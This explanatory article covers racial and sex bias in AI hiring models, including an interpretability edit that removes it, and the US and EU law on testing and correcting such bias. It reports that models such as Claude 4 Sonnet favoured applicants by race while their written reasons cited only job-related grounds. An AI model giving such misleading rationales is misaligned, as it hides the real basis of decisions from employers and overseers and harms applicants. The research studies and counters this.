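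The instructions worked in the simple version of the task, where the racial gap in interview rates stayed below 2 percentage points in the open models that Karvonen and Marks tested. They then added the employer's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With details from Meta, the gap in Mistral Small rose from 2 points to 11, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gap reached 15 points for some combinations of model, company and instruction. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men.

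The gaps remained about as large when Karvonen and Marks deleted a passage about diversity from Meta's description, though that passage might have prompted the models to favour minorities. The gaps also appeared with descriptions of General Motors and Palantir. Nobody has explained why Meta's paragraph about moving fast and building awesome things would have this effect.

Asking the models to write a sentence or two of reasoning before the decision removed the gap in the Meta version. The gap returned when the prompt said that only the top 10% of candidates should get an interview. An employer could therefore test its prompt carefully, find no bias, and later introduce bias by changing a line about how selective to be.

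Reading the models' reasons would not have revealed the problem. Karvonen and Marks searched them for any mention of race or sex and found none, even for the 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the name changed. In one case, it recommended Tamika Williams because her skills from government work were transferable, but rejected Todd Baker, who had the same CV, partly because he lacked experience at a modern technology company.

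Removing names would not have been enough either. When Karvonen and Marks replaced names with membership of a university's alumni network, models favoured applicants from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those from Georgetown and Emory. The universities also differ in other ways, such as prestige, so this result alone does not prove that the models were reacting to race.

### Editing the model's representation

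As an alternative to instructions, Karvonen and Marks change the numbers inside the model. The numbers for each fragment of text, at each layer of the model, define a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If texts about Black people and texts about white people produce points that differ consistently in one direction, an engineer can find that direction and remove the difference.

The procedure has three steps:

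1. Run the model on examples that state a person's race, and average the points for each group. Karvonen and Marks used Tamkin and colleagues' invented scenarios, so they needed no real applicant's race.
2. Take the direction from one average to the other, after adjusting for how much each number normally varies, and call it u. Measure how far each average lies along u, and call the midpoint b.
3. While the model reads an application, move every point v to the midpoint along that direction:

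v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u

The expression ⟨v, u⟩ is the position of v along u. If the averages for the two groups lie at 2 and 6, then b is their midpoint, 4, and a point at position 5 moves to 4 but otherwise stays the same. Karvonen and Marks made this change for race and sex together, at every layer.

In tests on four open models, the edit usually brought the gaps below one percentage point and never left one above 2.5, whichever company's details were in the prompt. It also reduced the preference for graduates of Howard and Morehouse. Since the edit's directions came from unrelated texts about race, that reduction is fairly good evidence that the preference was due to race.

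The edit guarantees mathematically only that every point ends up in the same position along a single direction. The model may also represent race in other directions, or in combinations of numbers that no single direction captures. The evidence that the edit prevents discrimination is therefore experimental, and it covers two racial groups, two sexes and one line of work. Karvonen and Marks's prompts also mostly lacked a detailed job description. Age, disability and religion might be harder to isolate than race and sex.

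The edit can damage a model's other abilities. On a standard test of general knowledge, Mistral Small and Gemma-2 27B lost less than half a percentage point, but Gemma-3 12B lost 3.7. A cruder edit, which set the position along u to zero instead of the midpoint, left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

The edit can also change how many people get interviews. In the realistic task, Gemma-3 12B's average interview rate rose from 53.5% to 67.0%, and Mistral Small's fell from 39.7% to 32.9%. Karvonen and Marks attribute these shifts mainly to correcting the bias, but that can't fully explain Gemma's rise. Closing even a 15-point gap by raising the lower rate to the higher one would raise the average by only 7.5 points. The edit must also have made Gemma select more people for interviews in general, so an employer would have to readjust the model's selectivity afterwards.

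Editing a model requires access to its internal numbers. A company that runs an open model on its own computers has this access. A company that pays to use GPT or Claude over the internet can choose the model's instructions and test the results, but only the developer can make the edit.

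## Whether the law permits the constraint

Most ways of equalising a model's results require data on people's protected characteristics, at least during training, so a law against unequal treatment may forbid the correction as well as the disparity.

Suppose an employer's blind model selects 50% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants. If the employer keeps the model, rejected Black applicants can bring a disparate-impact claim. If it sets a lower threshold for Black applicants, rejected white applicants can bring a disparate-treatment claim, and Title VII forbids different cutoffs by race on employment tests. Less overt options include measuring the gap without acting on it, dropping an input that widens it, or training a new blind model with a penalty for unequal selection rates. The new model would apply one formula and one threshold to everybody, but its developers would have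 used race to build it. US courts have not settled whether using race this way is discrimination.

### The firefighters' exam

The leading US case, *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), was about a written and oral exam. In 2003 the city of New Haven, Connecticut, tested firefighters who wanted to become lieutenants or captains:

| Exam | White candidates who passed | Black candidates who passed | Ratio of pass rates |
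|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant | 25 of 43 (58%) | 6 of 19 (32%) | 0.54 |
| Captain | 16 of 25 (64%) | 3 of 8 (38%) | 0.59 |

Both ratios are well below the regulators' four-fifths mark, and no Black candidate ranked high enough for any vacant post. The city feared a disparate-impact claim and threw out the results. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them five to four. It held that discarding the results because of the successful candidates' race was disparate treatment. An employer may do this only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact, which New Haven lacked.

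The majority added that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. So *Ricci* mainly restricts what an employer can do once people have taken a test and could lose their results. This distinction is harder to apply to software, because the same model scores last month's applicants and next month's. An employer that retrains the model after finding a gap is designing a new test for future applicants, who have no results yet. If it also reverses last month's decisions, it is acting much more like New Haven.

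In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. It objected that the universities' goals were too vague to measure, that categories such as "Asian" were too broad, and that the programmes had no end date. It also reasoned that when places are limited, favouring some applicants because of race disadvantages others.

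The case concerned the Constitution and the statute on federally funded programmes, not Title VII. The universities also considered race when deciding on individual applicants, which a blind model does not do. But the reasoning about limited places is a problem for anyone who trains a model to equalise selection rates in hiring, because job applicants also compete for a fixed number of places.

### Race-aware design

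Pauline Kim, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, defends much race-aware design. In *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), she objects to the assumption that any attention to race is a racial preference that an employer must defend as affirmative action. A developer may check whether the training data include enough Black applicants, or replace a target outcome that reflects past managers' prejudices. Both steps take race into account, but the finished model judges everyone by the same criteria, and no applicant was entitled to the flawed version.

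The hospital program that predicted cost instead of illness fits this argument well. Its designers could correct it only after researchers compared Black and white patients. White patients who lost their places in the extra-help scheme after the correction had received them because the program measured the wrong thing.

Joshua Kroll and colleagues were more cautious in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017). They read *Ricci* as a warning that an organisation could be liable if it corrected an algorithm after seeing unequal results, and concluded that developers should build fairness in from the start. Kim replied in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017) that the case does not stop an employer from auditing a model and changing how it treats future applicants. Jason Bent, in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (2020), treats race-aware constraints as affirmative action and concludes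 that the law can permit them. He relies partly on two Supreme Court decisions, *Weber* (1979) and *Johnson* (1987), which allowed some voluntary plans for correcting workforce imbalances.

Kim's argument is strongest when the developer fixes a mistake, such as a bad outcome variable, and weaker when the developer trains towards a chosen ratio. The blind model in Lipton and colleagues' simulation applied the same formula to everyone, but it gave credit for long hair only because hair length was a proxy for sex.

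### The opinion of June 2026

The US government now rejects most of this reasoning. On June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, answered a question from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) concludes that the EEOC's Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures are unconstitutional. The guidelines, which the EEOC and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978, describe how an employer can show that a hiring test with unequal results is nevertheless related to the job.

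The Office starts from the rule that the government may neither discriminate by race nor press others to do so. It then argues that almost every hiring practice disadvantages some group. An employer who is liable for that effect, whatever its intentions, will protect itself by making decisions by race, as New Haven did. The government would then be causing racial discrimination indirectly. The Office does not treat the disparate-impact provisions of Title VII as void. It reads them as a way to detect hidden intent, and narrows each stage of a claim:

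| Stage | The guidelines or the statute | The Office's reading |
|---|---|---|
| The employer's defence | The employer normally needs a detailed study showing that the test is valid | The practice need only be a rational way to serve a valid business purpose, and selection procedures are presumed to be job related |
| Cause | If the whole process has unequal results, the employer has to look for the part responsible | The complainant must identify the practice and prove that it caused the disparity |
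| Alternatives | The complainant can win if the employer refuses a suitable alternative | The alternative must work equally well and cost no more |

A hiring model would probably benefit from the presumption because it is a selection procedure. The second row is harder to apply to a hiring model because the Office does not explain how its requirement of a specific cause fits with Title VII's exception for processes that cannot be separated into parts.

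Most importantly for developers, the Office holds that even a race-neutral action is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. On this view, it would be unlawful to train a race-blind model with a penalty for unequal rates between racial groups, or to drop an input to narrow a racial gap. This would largely eliminate Kim's distinction between race-aware design and racial preference.

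The authority for this is mixed. The Office cites *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 voting-rights decision in which the Supreme Court required a strong inference of intentional discrimination. But it also relies on Justice Alito's dissent from the Court's refusal to hear a school admissions case, and on Justice Scalia's solo concurrence in *Ricci*. The *Ricci* majority left the constitutional question open. The Office does not discuss the majority's statement that employers may design a test with fairness to all races in mind.

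The history of disparate impact is also a difficulty for the Office. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the case that established disparate impact, the lower courts had found no discriminatory intent, and the Supreme Court ruled against the employer anyway. Congress then wrote disparate impact into the statute in 1991. The Office replies that intent was a serious possibility in *Griggs*, because the company had segregated its jobs and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect. That is a fair point about Duke Power, but the Court said Congress was concerned with the consequences of employment practices, not just their motivation.

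The third row of the table creates a further problem. To avoid liability for refusing a suitable alternative, an employer has to compare the racial effects of its options and choose one because of those effects. That sounds like acting in order to alter the racial balance.

Emily Black and colleagues point out in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) that developers can often train several models with about the same accuracy but different disparities, and argue that companies should have to search for the less discriminatory ones. Suppose that two models each classify 85% of applicants correctly, but the first selects Black applicants at 0.7 times the white rate and the second at 0.9 times. If the second costs no more, a complainant might meet even the Office's strict test. An employer who chose the second model because of its ratio could still face a claim from rejected white applicants.

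### What remains of the guidelines

The opinion is not a court ruling and binds only the EEOC. Private lawyers and state agencies can still bring disparate-impact claims, as the law firm Epstein Becker Green notes in *The Death of Disparate Impact*. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40 Year Old Guidance* reports that former EEOC leaders, including two former chairs, called the opinion "legally flawed" and warned that it could mislead employers.

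The EEOC has nevertheless begun to act on it. On June 29, the agency rescinded its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action. Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) explains that employers can no longer defend a programme by showing that they relied on those guidelines in good faith. *Weber* and *Johnson* are still precedents, because only the Supreme Court can overrule them.

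The rescission of the 1978 guidelines on hiring tests is moving more slowly. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, removed references to the guidelines from its hiring regulations effective July 31, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. The EEOC sent its proposed rescission to the White House for review, according to Law360. The government's regulatory agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027, according to the National Law Review, but the EEOC does not appear to have issued one by early December. The EEOC wrote in its summary that its rescission would not affect how other agencies use the guidelines.

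In July the EEOC (2026) also proposed to stop requiring the EEO-1 and related reports, in which employers count their workers by race and sex. Without these reports, employers would have one less reason to record these characteristics, and the agency would find it harder to notice disparities.

Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) says the opinion has complicated an employer's decision about whether to keep testing its model. If the employer finds a gap, white or male applicants may sue if it corrects the gap, and its own test may become evidence against it if it does nothing. Not testing avoids both problems but leaves the employer exposed to claims it could have foreseen. State law can also favour testing. Since October 2025, California's employment regulations have treated evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, as relevant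 to a claim about an automated hiring system.

### Colorado's two laws

Colorado tried to make companies look for such disparities before anyone sued. Its AI Act, which the governor signed in May 2024, would have required developers and users of systems for hiring, lending and similar decisions to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination". The term covered unlawful differences in treatment or impact. Companies using the systems would also have had to assess the systems' effects every year.

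On April 9, 2026, xAI, the developer of the Grok models, sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser. Its claims in *xAI v. Weiser* included violation of free speech and, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, vagueness, interference with interstate commerce and violation of equal protection. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* reports that the federal government asked to join the case two weeks later and that the court agreed.

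The Justice Department (2026) made two equal-protection arguments. It argued that the Act compelled discrimination, because a duty to prevent unintentional disparities forces companies to take race and sex into account. It also argued that the Act permitted discrimination in one direction, because it exempted algorithms meant to increase diversity or redress historic discrimination.

Colorado had a possible reply to each objection. The Act covered only differences that were already unlawful, so the state could say that the Act required care, not equal results. The exemption was for systems used solely to widen a pool of applicants, customers or participants, and encouraging more people to apply differs from choosing among them. But the first reply does not fully answer the Justice Department, because the department's complaint about pressure on employers also applies to existing disparate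 impact law.

The courts may never decide who was right about the Act. Weiser agreed to suspend enforcement while xAI's request for an injunction was pending, and on May 14, before the Act had taken effect, the governor signed a law that repealed and replaced it. The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, if the attorney general has finished the necessary rules by then (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*).

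The new law does not mention discrimination. A company must tell people when an automated tool will materially influence an important decision about them, such as one about a job, loan or housing. If the result is unfavourable, the company has 30 days to explain the decision and the tool's role in plain language. The person can ask to see the data, correct errors and have a human reconsider the decision, as far as that is commercially reasonable. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

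These rights would do little for Anna, the applicant with the three-year career break. Her record is accurate, so she has nothing to correct, and a reviewer who reads only her file cannot tell that the program gives women lower scores. She would at least learn that a program was used in the decision, which might help her bring a claim under ordinary discrimination law.

### Who answers for a hiring model

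The most closely watched US case on hiring software relies on that ordinary law. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software, and every one turned him down. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and got the rejection less than an hour later. In February 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers.

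Title VII defines "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer, and the statutes on age and disability do the same. Workday argued that it only supplies software. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California held that a vendor can be liable as an agent if employers delegate one of their traditional functions to it, such as rejecting applicants. Legally, an agent is a person or company that acts for another, so the agent would be Workday, not its program.

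Lin explained the need for this rule with a hypothetical vendor whose tool screens out graduates of historically Black colleges. The vendor knows this and the employers do not. Workday's lawyer accepted that the employers could not be liable for intentional discrimination unless they knew. If the vendor were not liable either, nobody would be. Lin also saw no reason to treat software differently from people. If the law did so, a company that calculated lower pensions for women could escape liability by selling employers a program that did the same calculation.

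The court allowed the case to continue on the assumption that Mobley's allegations were true. It did not find that Workday had discriminated, and it rejected his claims of intentional discrimination.

Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, argues that the ruling can survive the federal retreat from disparate impact, because the ruling depends on the common-law meaning of "agent" and not on EEOC guidance. Control is the hardest element to establish, because an agent acts under its principal's control and employers cannot inspect Workday's decision rules. Chang answers that a right of control is enough, and that employers have one because they can reconfigure the tool, switch it off, override it or end the contract. The power to end the contract is weak evidence of control, since customers have it over almost any supplier. The power to override individual decisions is better evidence. Chang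 would also exclude vendors that only supply a database, because they do not influence who gets an interview.

The age claims have gone furthest. In May 2025 Lin provisionally let applicants over 40 across the country join a collective action, and more than 15,000 have done so. Mealey's *Some AI Hiring Discrimination Claims Survive Dismissal Attempt* (2026) reports that in March 2026 she allowed the disparate-impact claims to proceed. In July she refused to let Workday appeal early on the age claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The June opinion does not threaten these claims directly. The Office of Legal Counsel set age discrimination aside because courts do not give age the strict constitutional scrutiny they give race.

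In June 2026 Lin also let claims under California law proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that these claims concern Workday's own conduct at its California headquarters, so its liability does not depend on its customers' liability. Lin also allowed one applicant to argue that the software could use signs of medical leave as a proxy for disability.

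Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday asked Lin on November 10 to dissolve the age collective and refuse wider class actions over race, sex, age and disability. Workday says that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the 15,000 people, that each employer configures the features differently, and that recruiters make the decisions. It also says that applicants describe the same rejections from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. A comparison of rejection rates would be strong evidence, but individual accounts do not show how often each group was rejected. The hearing is set for March 9, 2027.

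A lack of data can protect a vendor, as one of Workday's arguments shows. Workday says the applicants' expert did not analyse age because the data the applicants obtained for the case do not include it. Workday has tested its tools for bias, but in May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that the test data are privileged because Workday's lawyers had curated them (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*). The ruling may encourage vendors to test their products frankly, but it deprives applicants of what could be the best evidence for either side.

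If Workday loses, responsibility will fall on a company that can change the model, which most employers cannot do. Vendors would then have more reason to check results by race, sex and age across all their customers. In the US, the main legal risk is in how they act on what they find, while in Europe even collecting the data can be unlawful.

### Permission to look in the EU

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids processing "special categories" of personal data, such as ethnic origin and health, unless an exception applies. Explicit consent is one exception, but a job applicant who fears rejection can hardly consent freely. Marvin van Bekkum and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius concluded in *Using Sensitive Data to Prevent Discrimination by Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that the GDPR generally prevents organisations from using such data to test their systems for discrimination.

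The EU's AI Act of 2024 created an exception for the providers of high-risk systems, a class that includes most hiring and credit-scoring software. An amendment in force since July 2026 moved the exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to organisations that use such systems and to other kinds of AI. An organisation may process special categories of data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and only if it meets six conditions:

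1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
2. The organisation limits reuse of the data by technical means and applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, such as replacing names with codes.
3. It strictly controls and documents access, so that only authorised people bound by confidentiality can see the data.
4. It does not transmit the data to other parties or let them have access.
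5. It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
6. It records why it needed the data and why other data would not do.

The fourth condition could be awkward for a vendor such as Workday, whose customers receive the applications, and for a company that wants an outside auditor. The fifth assumes that bias stays corrected. Karvonen and Marks found that adding a line about selectivity to a prompt could bring back a racial gap. A company that had deleted its data would have to collect it again to notice the gap.

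Article 4a is an exception only to data-protection law, so equality law still applies to how a company corrects any bias it finds. The EU's Court of Justice has allowed employers to prefer a woman over an equally qualified man where women are under-represented, if they also consider his individual circumstances (*Marschall*, 1997). It has rejected a preference for women who were less qualified than the men they displaced (*Abrahamsson*, 2000). A lower threshold for all women would therefore be hard to defend, while better training data would be much safer. The legal risk of a blind model trained to equalise rates is somewhere between the two, as it is in the US.

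### Sex and age are not sensitive data

The special categories in data law do not match the grounds in equality law:

| Characteristic | Protected by the EU equality directives | Special category of data |
|---|---|---|
| Racial or ethnic origin | Yes | Yes |
| Religion or belief | Yes | Yes |
| Sexual orientation | Yes | Yes |
| Disability | Yes | Usually, as data about health |
| Sex | Yes | No |
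| Age | Yes | No |
| Trade union membership | No | Yes |
| Genetic data | No | Yes |

An employer can check its model for sex or age discrimination without Article 4a, as long as it has an ordinary legal basis, such as a legitimate interest, and follows the general rules on personal data. It must do much more to check for ethnic discrimination, so it may well test only for the kinds of bias that are easiest to measure. An employer that wants to know how its model treats older Muslim women needs data on their age, sex and religion, and the stricter rules apply to the data on religion.

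It is also unclear when a proxy counts as special-category data. In 2022 the Court of Justice held that the name of a person's spouse can be special-category data because it may reveal sexual orientation. By the same reasoning, a surname or birthplace might sometimes count as data about ethnic origin. A company could then be processing special-category data even if it has no column for any sensitive characteristic.

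British law lets organisations process data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation to monitor equality of opportunity, but not to make decisions about particular individuals. This permits audits but provides little support for using a program that needs an applicant's ethnicity to choose a threshold.

### Whether the exception is wise

European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, opposed the package that contained Article 4a as a rollback of digital protections. In 2021 it published a broader criticism of this kind of remedy, *Beyond Debiasing*. Agathe Balayn and Seda Gürses argue there that debiasing turns social and political problems into technical ones and leaves the solution to the companies that build the systems. A company can make its error rates equal without asking whether it should use the system at all. If a government unfairly searches poor people's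 records for fraud, searching every ethnic group's records with equal accuracy does not solve the problem.

Holding data on protected characteristics also carries risks. During the Second World War, the German occupiers used Dutch population registers that recorded religion to help find Jews. A company today is more likely to leak its data or use it for another purpose, which could harm people from minorities the most. Article 4a's conditions address these risks, but only if companies follow them and regulators have time to check.

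The case for the exception is that comparing how a model treats two groups requires some way of telling who belongs to each. Without records of patients' race, for example, hospitals could have kept believing that the cost-prediction program was fair because it ignored race. Synthetic data cannot always replace real records, because a developer who does not know how a model treats real minority applicants may not know what to simulate.

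EDRi's broader objection is strongest for systems that nobody needs, where Article 4a may make a bad idea look respectable. It is weaker for lending or hiring, where decisions have to be made anyway and humans may be just as biased. The privacy objection applies in both cases, which is a good reason to prefer small samples of volunteers over a permanent record of every applicant's ethnicity. A sample of a few thousand is often enough to detect a large gap, but not a small gap or one that affects a small group.
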